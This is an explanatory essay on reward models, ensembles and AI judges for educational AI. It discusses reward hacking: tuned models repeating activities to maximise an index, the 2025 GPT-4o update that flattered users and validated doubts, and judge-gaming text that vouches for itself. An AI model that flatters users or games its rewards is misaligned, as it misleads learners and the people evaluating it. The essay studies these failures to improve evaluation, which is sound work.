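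Some faults appeared whichever ensemble was used. Tuning an assistant for helpfulness raised the share of answers in list form to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries tuned for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original text, because people had slightly preferred summaries with those features and tuning exaggerated the preference. Summaries tuned for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models gave these changes higher scores, so neither an average nor a pessimistic score could prevent them.

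*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure on school-level maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. The reward rose more smoothly with several language models as evaluators than with one. In both cases, though, after enough training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Averaging reward models has the same limit as averaging teachers, which is that shared errors survive. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this with a standard formula. If each of *J* reward models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors correlate at $\rho$ on average, the error variance of their mean score is

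$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, five models remove 32% of the error variance, and a thousand would remove only 40%, because the models share the other 60%. The remaining error can inflate the winning draft's score more when there are more drafts to choose from. The limit on how far that score can overstate the draft's quality grows with the square root of log *n*, where *n* is the number of drafts, so it is about 58% higher for 1,000 drafts than for 16.

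For the fraction product, the shared errors would include any biases the four teachers have in common. If all four overvalue polished explanations, every reward model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same, even if the models have different starting points or use different language models. An ensemble can reduce the errors that come from fitting a reward model to 300 pairs, but it can't add the judgement of a fifth teacher who would have rated those explanations lower.

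A pessimistic reward can make matters worse. Suppose five reward models all score a polished explanation at about 2.0, and score a less familiar one, which asks the pupil to draw the fractions, at 3.2, 2.9, 2.5, 1.6 and 1.3. The second has the higher average, at 2.3, but subtracting its standard deviation of 0.73 gives a pessimistic score of 1.57, so the polished one ranks higher. That is the right choice if the high scores for the drawing task were flukes, but if the models agree about the polished explanation only because they learned the same mistake from the same teachers, the pessimistic score rewards that mistake.

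Low disagreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that their scores are right. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can show whether they are right. If every model scores polished explanations one point too high, the scores look the same as if those explanations were one point better. A team needs outside evidence of quality to tell the difference, but noise in that evidence looks like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other, ideally from different sources. For the fraction product, these could be pupils' answers to a later question and ratings from a teacher at another school who was not on the panel.

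## Two cases in which the score rose and quality fell

The experiments that produced the rising and then falling curves used a language model in place of human judges. Two other cases involved real people. In one, trained educators rated a model's lesson plans lower after researchers had tuned it to score well on an index of good teaching. In the other, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it, although test users had liked it.

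### An index of how well teaching suits the learner

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz wanted to measure whether an AI tutor adapts its teaching to the learner. They gave a model a story of about 100 words describing a learner and asked it to plan five activities. For each activity, the model chose one of four options for each of the difficulty of the content, the kind of thinking task, the amount of support, the way the learner would take part, and the approach to the subject. The model also briefly explained each choice, but the index scores only the choices.

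The scores come from eleven tables, which the researchers based on theories of learning and fixed before scoring any plans. Each table gives a value from −1 to 1 for how well an option suits one fact about the situation, such as what the learner already knows or whether she is working alone. Suppose a learner is at the skill-building stage and her goal is to remember and understand how to add fractions. The four thinking tasks then get these scores (the fraction activities are invented, but the values are the researchers').

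| Thinking task | Example | Value for her stage | Value for her goal | Score (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a representation | Draw 1/2 and 1/3 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Repeated practice | Add six pairs of fractions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Applying it in a context | Adjust a recipe | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Connecting ideas | Relate fractions to decimals | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |

A plan's index is the average score of its 25 choices, five for each of the five activities.

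### Why repeating one activity scores highest

Averaging the separate scores for each activity gives the highest score to a plan that repeats its best activity, as the scores for the thinking task alone show.

| Plan | Scores of the five activities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Draw, practise, practise, recipe, decimals | 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, −0.50, −0.75 | 0.10 |
| Draw, draw, practise, practise, practise | 0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.55 |
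| Practise five times | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 |

Many teachers would prefer the first plan, which starts with a picture and ends with new uses for the skill. It scores only 0.10 because the recipe and the decimals are too advanced for the pupil described in the story. The index scores the whole plan against her starting level, which is reasonable for the first activity but not for the fifth, because by then she has learned from the previous four.

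Most rubrics for AI tutors, including some that developers now use for training, also score each teaching decision separately against fixed criteria and average the results, as Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz point out.

### What tuning on the index did

The researchers first scored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 invented scenarios. Its average index was 0.29, and 96% of its plans scored between 0 and 0.5. Gemini's weights aren't public, so the researchers instead tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 589 cases from the kinds of situation where Gemini had done worst.

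The model was trained to imitate finished plans, without reinforcement learning or preference pairs. Each plan contained the highest-scoring option for every choice, so the same five options appeared in all five activities of every plan. The explanations came from a bank of 100 stock phrases that didn't mention the learner.

The tuned model repeated its choices in every plan it wrote, including its plans for 200 learners who weren't in the training data. Before tuning, Qwen had never repeated itself in this way. The average index for those 200 learners was 0.42 after tuning, compared with 0.30 before.

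The tuned model also stopped adapting its choice of thinking task to the learner, and gave all 200 new learners repeated practice. The score for this choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, below the 0.135 that random choices would average across the 2,000 scenarios. The overall index still rose, because gains on the other four choices outweighed the loss.

This second failure has a different cause from the first. The best thinking task depends on the learner's stage, so giving everyone practice isn't the best policy even according to the index. But the stories, which another language model had written, barely indicated that stage. Gemini and untuned Qwen identified it little or no better than chance (kappas of 0.16 and 0.05), and a simple classifier based on the words in the stories did no better. The tuned model had little information about the learner's stage, so it gave the same answer for everyone.

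### What the educators thought

Thirty-one educators completed two rounds of ratings, several weeks apart. All had a degree in education and were enrolled in a graduate programme on AI and education. Each rated eight of the 38 cases, and each case received between four and eleven ratings. The raters saw the learner's story and the whole plan, including the explanations. They scored overall suitability and each of the five kinds of choice from 1 to 5, without knowing the index scores or which plans had changed.

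The first round used the 30 Gemini plans with the lowest index and the eight with the highest. In the second round, the researchers replaced the 30 low-scoring plans with the tuned model's plans for the same learners and kept the other eight.

| Plans | Index, first round | Index, second round | Rating, first round | Rating, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lowest-scoring, then replaced | 0.05 | 0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
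| 8 highest-scoring, unchanged | 0.59 | 0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

Ratings of the replaced plans fell on all six questions. Ratings of the unchanged plans hardly changed, so the educators had not simply become stricter or tired of the exercise. The fall was no larger for plans whose index had risen more, so the index seems to have been unrelated to the educators' judgement rather than opposed to it.

At least some of the educators clearly marked the tuned plans down for repetition. Two people coded a fifth of the comments and found complaints about repetition in 19–25% of those on the weakest aspect of the tuned plans, and in at most 3% of those on the weakest aspect of the originals. Educators who complained about repetition gave the tuned plans an average of 2.2.

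But educators who named some other weakness still gave an average of only 3.2, more than a point below the original 4.46. Some of them may have noticed the repetition and thought something else was worse, since the form asked only for the weakest aspect. The explanations probably lowered their ratings too. Tuning had shortened them from an average of 16.7 words to 11.9, and the share of their words that also appeared in the learner's story had dropped from 21% to 3%. Of the tuned model's 750 explanations for these cases, 748 were copied word for word from the phrase bank. An educator could reasonably mark a plan down for that even if its activities were varied.

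The generic explanations came from the way the researchers wrote the training examples, not from the index. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects, and suggest repeating the experiment with explanations the model writes itself.

The change of model is another possible cause. The educators compared Gemini's plans with those of a tuned Qwen, and nobody rated plans from the untuned Qwen. The researchers argue that the two models were equivalent before tuning, because untuned Qwen matched Gemini on the index (0.059 against 0.051), repeated itself about as often, and referred to the learner about as much in its explanations. The match on the index is weak evidence of this, because in the first round the educators' ratings had no detectable relationship with the index. The other two similarities are more relevant, but educators might still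 have found the untuned Qwen's plans worse in some way that none of these measures captures.

The evidence has other limits. The 30 rated cases were among the 589 training cases, so the educators judged the model on learners it had been trained on. The repetition also appeared in plans for new learners, but no one rated those plans. The raters were graduate students rather than working teachers, and the researchers trained each version of the model only once. The repetition is well established, since it appeared in every plan from all four versions trained on the top-scoring plans, but how much it lowered the educators' ratings is uncertain.

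### Letting the learner change

The researchers tried an obvious repair, which was to let the learner progress during the plan. They rescored the existing plans with the same eleven tables, but moved the learner up one stage every two activities and treated her as informed from the third activity onwards. The tuned plans' advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07. With faster and slower schedules it ranged from −0.02 to 0.15 and was never significantly negative. Changes in the new score also didn't track changes in the educators' ratings.

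The fraction example shows how this can happen. With the researchers' values for a pupil who progresses, the varied plan's average for the thinking task rises from 0.10 to 0.30, while the average for five rounds of practice drops from 0.75 to 0.40. Repetition no longer gets the highest possible score, but it still beats the varied plan. The recipe now scores well for her stage, but her goal hasn't changed and still counts against it. The new score also still doesn't measure how one activity prepares for the next, so a plan gets no credit for drawing the fractions before practising with them.

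Other models were trained on examples that corrected only one kind of choice and left the rest of the plan varied. The best of these raised the index from 0.185 to about 0.25 on the training cases, while the models that learned the top-scoring plans reached 0.40. The researchers conclude that only repetitive plans can score highly. That seems too strong, because each of these models had corrected examples for only one of the five kinds of choice and so was unlikely to achieve the full gain. In the table above, a plan with two kinds of activity still scores 0.55 out of a possible 0.75.

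### A valid measure and a safe training target

A score can rank existing content well and still be harmful to maximise. Gemini's 2,000 plans were all varied, so even a perfect validation study on them would not have shown how the index scores a plan that repeats one activity five times.

The experiment supports this distinction less directly than the researchers suggest, because their index may not have been a valid measure. They based it on established theories and argue that it would pass a standard checklist for validity. Yet educators rated plans with an index of 0.05 as highly as those with an index of 0.59. Either the index measured something educators don't value, or their ratings were too uniformly high to show a relationship. Without knowing which, we can't say that a valid measure failed as a target. The argument from the tables doesn't have this weakness, since it applies however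 accurate the individual scores are.

The optimised score here came from theory and the teachers' ratings served as the check, so the experiment isn't evidence that tuning on teachers' ratings makes content worse. It does offer a quick test for any score, which is to construct the output that would score highest and read it before training. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend that anyone who publishes a benchmark for AI tutors also publish its highest-scoring answer. Doing this for their index would have taken a few minutes and revealed the problem without any raters. It's harder with a reward model, which has no simple formula to maximise, but a team can still read the highest-scoring outputs from a large batch.

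### What a generous panel can detect

In the first round, 90% of the educators' ratings were a 4 or a 5, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was about 0. The same educators' ratings still fell sharply when the plans got much worse, even though their first-round ratings were nearly useless by the usual standards.

The two findings are compatible because an average of 4.46 leaves about half a point of room for improvement and nearly three and a half for decline. A panel that rates this highly can't confirm that tuning has made good content better, and it will struggle to choose between two good versions, but it can still detect a serious failure.

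Detecting an average fall also takes much less precision than ranking individual outputs. Suppose four teachers each rate 30 explanations before tuning and 30 after, and ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point. If the ratings were independent, the change in the average would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2/120}$, or 0.13 points. A fall of 1.43 points is eleven times that, but a fall of 0.2 points is only one and a half times, so the panel would probably miss it. In practice the standard error would be larger, because ratings of the same explanation tend to be correlated.

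Agreement rose to 0.27 in the second round, which mixed eight good plans with 30 damaged ones that were much worse. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, the gap between the two groups would account for nearly all of that agreement. The rise therefore doesn't mean the educators had become good at ranking plans. They could tell the damaged plans from the good ones, but they may not have agreed on which damaged plan was worst.

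Without the eight unchanged plans, the fall from 4.46 to 3.03 could have meant that the raters were in a worse mood, or that seeing AI-written plans for a second time had made them more critical. The raters also saw all five activities together. If they had rated one activity at a time, they could not have noticed the repetition.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and then withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy narrowly, as a model's endorsement of a false belief that the user has signalled. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broader problem, in which the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

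OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, and the weight on each affects the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

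An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. A pupil has written 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. An honest reply, which points out that 2/5 is less than the 1/2 he started with, gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.6 from a signal based on pupils' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A flattering reply, which praises his clear thinking, gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the first change gives the pupils' ratings a quarter of the total weight, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.675. A second change moves another quarter of the weight from the main reward to a different signal that also favours pleasant replies and gives these two the same scores as the pupils' ratings. That change would also be harmless alone, but with both changes the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70.

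OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its offline evaluations, in which a model answers a fixed set of test prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it now calls wrong.

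The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account leaves some doubt about the cause. The company calls it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* more generally blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Press reports also describe a firmer internal warning than OpenAI does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on New York Times reporting,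 a team warned specifically about sycophancy, and managers overrode the warning because engagement metrics took priority.

### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model first. These commitments give expert testers more say than they had in April, though OpenAI still decides what to release.

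OpenAI also began training against sycophancy directly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On an offline test where lower is better, the result fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

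These are large improvements, but they raise the same question about measures and targets. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the tests scored sycophancy the same way the training reward did. If they did, some of the improvement could come from sycophantic responses that the scorer misses but a person would notice. Blind ratings by people who had no part in training would help settle this.

### Two different faults

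The tutoring index failed because of how it combined scores, even if each score was correct for its own activity. With the thumbs signal, the scores for individual responses were themselves wrong. A user who approves of flattery gives a high score to a flattering but bad answer, and averaging the scores differently would not correct this.

More data would not have fixed either fault. According to The Decoder, OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of comparisons, many thousands of times as many as four teachers could supply. If users tend to prefer agreeable answers, a larger sample only measures that preference more precisely. The tendency doesn't seem limited to ChatGPT's users. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and a measurable bias in human preference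 data towards answers that match the user's views. A formal analysis cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) shows that tuning can then enlarge the bias.

The two faults call for different precautions. A team can discover the repetition problem by examining the scoring formula before collecting any ratings. The formula for counting thumbs doesn't show that people like flattery, so the team needs separate evidence about which answers people approve of to discover that.

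Teachers' ratings could have both faults, since teachers who rate explanations one at a time can't penalise repetition across them and may share a liking for warm or polished text. Their training gives them some protection that ChatGPT's users lacked. They also judge feedback on a pupil's work rather than their own, so they have less reason to be flattered by it, though they may still overvalue praise that they think the pupil will enjoy.

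The checks also differed in how independent they were of the training signal. The educators' ratings had played no part in building the index or the training examples, so they could reveal errors in the index. OpenAI's A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of evidence that the update had added to training. If that feedback favoured flattery during training, it would have done so in the test too. A team repeats this mistake if the four teachers whose ratings trained the generator are also the only judges of the result, because any taste they share will make the tuned explanations look better to them.

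## Whether rubrics and AI judges can extend a small panel

Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than a few teachers can give. Song and colleagues, for example, scored 40,960 responses in each EduAlign training run. At two minutes a rating, each teacher on a panel would need almost 1,400 hours to score them all. A team can therefore leave most of the scoring to an AI judge, and have its teachers set the standard and check how well the judge applies it.

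The teachers first write a rubric or correct a draft of one. They then score a calibration set of perhaps 200 explanations and give a reason for each score. The team runs the judge on the same explanations, reads the cases where it differs most from the teachers, and revises the rubric or adds scored examples to the judge's prompt. For example, if the judge passes an explanation that only tells the pupil he "added the bottoms", but a teacher fails it because it never says why halves and thirds can't be added directly, the team can add that requirement to the rubric. The team then measures agreement between the judge and the teachers on explanations not used in the revisions. If agreement is good enough, the judge scores the thousands of outputs that tuning produces. To save time, the team can also have a large judge label many outputs once, then train a smaller reward model to predict those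 labels.

### Oak National Academy's judge

*Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge of this kind for Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy. Oak is a publicly funded UK body that publishes free teaching material. The judge was GPT-4o with prompts based on Oak's curriculum principles. It scored 4,985 of Aila's lessons on 24 criteria, such as cultural bias and whether quiz questions get harder. Users had made 2,249 of the lessons with Aila, and Aila had written the rest on its own.

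The check against teachers was much narrower, covering only one criterion, whether the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question are close enough to the right one to challenge pupils. Twenty Oak teachers scored questions from 1 to 5 and gave reasons. The researchers excluded one teacher's scores, which left 311 questions, each scored by a single teacher.

The judge was too strict at first, often because it rated the answer options as too different in meaning. The researchers then grouped the teachers' reasons for their scores into themes. Teachers gave low scores when, for example, a question asked for a positive effect of multinational food companies and only one option was positive, so a pupil could answer it without knowing anything about the subject. They gave high scores when the wrong answers were common misconceptions. The researchers added these themes and some example questions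 to the judge's prompt.

| Comparison with the teacher's score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gave the same score | 19% | 27% |
| Judge was within one point | 50% | 61% |
| Judge gave a lower score | 75% | 62% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The teachers' reasons clearly helped, although in Lin, Hirota and colleagues' study, experts' stated criteria mostly failed to help a model match the experts. Oak's teachers explained individual scores, and such explanations may be easier to apply than general criteria. But the researchers seem to have measured the improvement on the same 311 questions that the reasons and examples came from, so agreement on new questions could be lower.

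Clark (2025) writes in *How do we ensure our AI-generated resources are high-quality?* that Oak also put the findings into Aila's own prompt, but she gives no figures for the effect. Teachers' reasons can therefore be useful to a generator even if the judge isn't reliable enough to train it.

### What an agreement of 0.32 permits

Quadratic weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by its square, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. It compares the average squared gap between two raters with the average expected if each kept the same spread of scores but the scores were paired at random:

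$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\text{observed average squared gap}}{\text{average squared gap expected by chance}}.$$

After the revision, the average squared gap between the judge's rounded scores and the teachers' was 3.0. A kappa of 0.32 implies that pairing the scores at random would have given about 4.4 (1 − 3.0/4.4 = 0.32), so the gap was about a third smaller than expected by chance.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives a target of 60% exact agreement for machines that grade pupils' work on a six-point scale. Oak's judge reached 27% on a five-point scale. The paper also warns that weighted kappa is sensitive to how the scale is built, and cites a recommendation to examine the full pattern of agreement as well.

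Strictness explains part of the problem in Oak's case. The published counts imply that the revised judge scored questions 0.6 to 1.1 points lower on average than the teachers did. This gap would cancel out when the judge compares two questions, but removing it would raise kappa only to between 0.35 and 0.44. If the judge's scores correlate with a teacher's at about 0.4, the two would agree on which of two random questions is better 63% of the time, under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier.

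A judge this weak can still be useful for comparing two versions of a lesson assistant, which is one of Oak's uses for it. Random errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of lessons, so the comparison can be reliable if the judge is equally biased towards both versions.

The judge is less useful for finding individual faults. Clark, Henkel and colleagues report in *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons* that when the revised judge gave a question a 1, the teacher had also given it a 1 only 22% of the time. They consider this strictness helpful because it flags more potential problems, but staff then have to read many false alarms. Tuning depends most on recognising the best outputs, and the judge gave a 5 to only 18% of the questions that teachers had given a 5. When it did give a 5, the teacher had done the same half the time.

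### The panel as a ceiling

Oak's judge could also be better than these figures suggest, because a teacher's score is itself an imperfect measure of quality. If one teacher's ratings have a reliability of 0.30, as in the fraction product, even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only √0.30, or 0.55. A judge that correlates with them at 0.4 would then have a respectable correlation of 0.4/0.55 = 0.73 with the considered judgement of similar teachers. If the reliability were 0.80, that correlation would be only 0.45. No two teachers scored the same question, so we can't tell from Oak's data which reliability is closer to the truth.

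A common standard is that a machine should agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) sensibly applied this standard before using GPT-4o to score pupils' written science answers, comparing it with human raters on a random tenth of the data. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.740 among the human raters and 0.752 with GPT-4o included.

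When teachers agree poorly, this standard is too easy to meet. If four teachers' ratings correlate at 0.30 with each other, a judge whose ratings correlate at 0.30 with each teacher's would pass, but it would be only as good as one more teacher. It would pick the right winner in 68% of pairs, compared with 79% for the four teachers' average.

An AI judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which wasn't about education, four of 54 AI judges did so by a clear margin, although the people's average kappa with each other was already 0.80. This can happen because a judge whose ratings are close to the people's average lacks the quirks that make any two people differ.

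Validation against a small panel can also favour the wrong judge. Suppose one judge predicts exactly how teachers in general would rate each explanation, while another predicts the lasting preferences of the four teachers on the panel. With the variance shares used earlier, the variance in the four teachers' average rating consists of 24 parts general quality, 8 parts their particular reactions and 5 parts occasional error. The first judge would correlate with that average at √(24/37) = 0.81, and the second at √(32/37) = 0.93. A team that picks the higher correlation will therefore choose the second judge. That suits a department that wants content in its own voice, but the first judge would be better for a company selling to other schools.

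A judge's correlation with the teachers' average rating also may not show whose standard it has learned. If two teachers want explanations, two want guiding questions, and the two standards are unrelated, a judge that matches the first standard perfectly and ignores the second correlates with the average at 0.71. So does a judge that correlates with each standard at 0.5. The team can tell these two judges apart by comparing their ratings with each teacher's separately.

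### A reward model checked by ten experts

Song and colleagues went further than Oak by tuning generators on the judge's scores. They trained a reward model on 27,390 answers that GPT-5 had scored for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity. GPT-5 wrote 12,390 of these answers, and two small models wrote the rest, which served as examples of weak work.

Ten experts then scored 500 question-answer pairs whose questions the reward model had not seen in training. Its scores correlated with the experts' most common rating at 0.76 for helpfulness, 0.84 for personalisation and 0.89 for creativity. A reward model trained on data that predated GPT-5's revision of the rubrics and prompts reached 0.62, 0.69 and 0.71. The 500 pairs came from the same revised pool as the better model's training data, which may explain some of the improvement.

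The correlations are high, but the researchers don't report how well the ten experts agreed. Recording only the most common rating can hide disagreement. If four experts give an answer 5, three give it 3 and three give it 2, the recorded rating is 5, although six of the ten thought the answer was mediocre or worse. The test answers also came from GPT-5, whereas during tuning the reward model had to score text from a generator that was being trained to raise those scores.

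The generators were two Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The tuning method gave extra weight to whichever quality was furthest below its maximum. Afterwards, five researchers and doctoral students who work on AI in education rated answers to 200 questions, most of them about schoolwork. They did not know which model had written each answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same answers.

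| Model and rater | Helpfulness | Personalisation | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, experts | 4.58 → 4.79 | 3.60 → 4.32 | 3.12 → 4.09 |
| 7B, Claude | 4.58 → 4.80 | 3.48 → 3.92 | 2.98 → 4.02 |
| 32B, experts | 4.60 → 4.89 | 3.76 → 4.52 | 3.18 → 4.29 |
| 32B, Claude | 4.65 → 4.88 | 3.52 → 4.08 | 3.00 → 4.14 |

(Each cell shows the average score out of 5 before and after tuning.)

This is the best evidence here that training on an AI judge's rewards can produce answers that people also rate more highly. During the smaller model's training, the reward model's creativity score rose by about 1.8 points and the experts' ratings rose by 1.0. For personalisation, the gains were 1.15 and 0.73. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that more than half of the apparent gain was real by the experts' standards.

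The experts rated the same three qualities that the training had rewarded, so their ratings could show whether the reward model had misapplied its rubric but were less suited to finding what the rubric left out. Results were mixed on two public benchmarks with other criteria. On EduBench, with a DeepSeek model as judge, instruction-following scores on one task rose from 7.54 to 9.00 for the smaller generator and from 8.89 to 9.14 for the larger one.

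Some scores fell on ELMES, with a Qwen model as judge. For explaining a concept, the score for how well the answer suited its role fell from 3.3 to 2.1 for the smaller generator and from 4.3 to 2.7 for the larger one, apparently out of 5. Scores for the feasibility of lesson plans under real teaching conditions also fell, from 3.6 to 3.1 and from 4.1 to 3.5. Two other tuning algorithms run with the same settings showed similar falls in role suitability, so the reward or the prompts are a likelier cause than the new algorithm. Each model was trained once, and the scores are all multiples of 0.1, which suggests that each task had only about ten test items.

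### Better teaching and worse instruction following

*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reward can improve one quality at the expense of another. It used GPT-4.1-mini to compare pairs of educational texts on qualities such as factual accuracy, engagement and clear sequencing, then trained a small model to score each text separately on each quality. On new pairs, the differences between the small model's scores predicted GPT-4.1-mini's choices 91.7% of the time. No teacher's ratings were involved, so this figure measures how well one model imitates another.

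The researchers used the scores as rewards to tune Qwen3-4B on 1,008 tasks that a teacher of early reading might give an assistant. They also tried an answer-structure reward, for which another AI judge compared each answer with a stronger model's example on length, formatting and how well it followed the instructions.

| Reward | Wins on teaching quality | Wins on following instructions |
|---|---|---|
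| Answer structure only | 68.2% | 64.9% |
| Learned quality scores only | 77.7% | 40.5% |
| Both | 81.1% | 68.2% |

(The figures show how often the judge preferred the tuned model to the original.)

With 73 test tasks, the 40.5% has a standard error of almost six points, so on its own it could be a chance result. The 28-point gap between it and the combined reward is much harder to explain by chance. Garrod and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with overoptimisation, though they didn't test the cause. One plausible cause is that the quality scorer was trained to score a text without the request that produced it. If a teacher asks for a one-sentence hint about 1/2 + 1/3 and the generator writes a well-sequenced page, such a scorer can't mark the page down for ignoring the request.

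Adding the second reward fixed the loss in instruction following without reducing the gain in teaching quality. The researchers noticed the loss only because they measured instruction following separately. The 81.1% figure is weak evidence about teaching, because Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the only judge and its criteria for teaching quality overlapped by design with the training rubrics. Garrod and colleagues call for assessments by educators and studies of learning.

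### Consistency, cost and reasons

An AI judge costs far less than a panel and can rate more consistently than a tired teacher. *Judging the Judges* cites a study in which GPT-4's ratings of the same work correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 across repeated trials. But consistency removes only random error. Oak ran its judge ten times on each question and averaged the scores, and the judge was still too strict.

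An AI judge can also write out its reasons, which teachers can read and correct, as Oak's experience shows. But experts may accept a judge's reasons and still reject its scores. In *Judging the Judges*, two science education experts reviewed three AI models' scores and reasons for 12 curriculum units. They accepted 82% of Claude's reasons but only 37% of its scores. Averaged over all three models, they accepted 86% of reasons and 70% of scores. A teacher who checks only the judge's reasons may therefore approve a judge whose scores she would reject.

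The same study shows how an AI judge can match experts without being able to tell good material from bad. The experts accepted 87% of the scores from Google's Gemini, the highest share of the three models. But the researchers had chosen units already known to be good, and Gemini gave nearly everything full marks, with an average score of 2.96 out of 3. The experts also saw each score before deciding whether to accept it, which probably made them accept more.

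Critics argue that AI judges diverge from experts where expertise matters most. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, teachers' comments showed a clear favourite among the systems, but the AI judge's scores for them differed by less than 7% of the scale, and it gave all of them nearly full marks on several criteria. The researchers call the judge consistent but less discerning than the teachers. The teachers' own rubric scores were also inconclusive, so the rubric is at least partly responsible.

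Training a judge for a specific task can help considerably. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, trained small models to judge whether feedback on essays was specific, helpful and valid, and compared their judgements with those of three education experts. On helpfulness, the chosen model picked the same feedback as the experts in 86% of pairs, compared with 62% for GPT-5.1 with a detailed prompt. The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because the published figures imply that always giving the same answer would have scored above 70%, which is also better than GPT-5.1 did. The trained model's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still good at 0.62.

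In 70.3% of comparisons, the experts also preferred the essay revised with the feedback that the trained judges had ranked highest to the one revised with the lowest-ranked feedback. However, a small language model made the revisions in place of a pupil, and choosing between the best and worst of eight drafts is easier than choosing between two good ones.

An expert's answer can also help a judge. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026), the judge checked how many teaching points from an expert's model answer each response covered, and reached a weighted kappa of 0.655 with expert scores. This kappa used linear weights, so it isn't directly comparable with Oak's. For the fraction product, teachers would have to write a model explanation for each of the 300 errors, which might be a better use of their time than some of the rating. But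 the judge would then reward similarity to one teacher's way of explaining.

### A second proxy

Critics object more fundamentally that a judge's score is a proxy for teachers' ratings, which are already a proxy for learning. They are right, but ordinary RLHF has the same two layers, since its reward model also stands in for the teachers. The choice is between a reward model that has learned too little from 300 pairs and a judge that draws on much more knowledge but has its own biases.

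*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is real quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when tuning increases $B$ instead of quality. For example, judges may give credit for length, or for text that vouches for itself, such as an explanation that ends "This shows exactly where your mistake was" without having shown it.

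*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the generator's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the generator is fitting its answers to the training judge, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one judge gives higher scores. As a remedy, the paper proposes leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at random at each step, so that the generator never has a fixed target. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge isn't ground truth, and it could share some of the training judge's biases.

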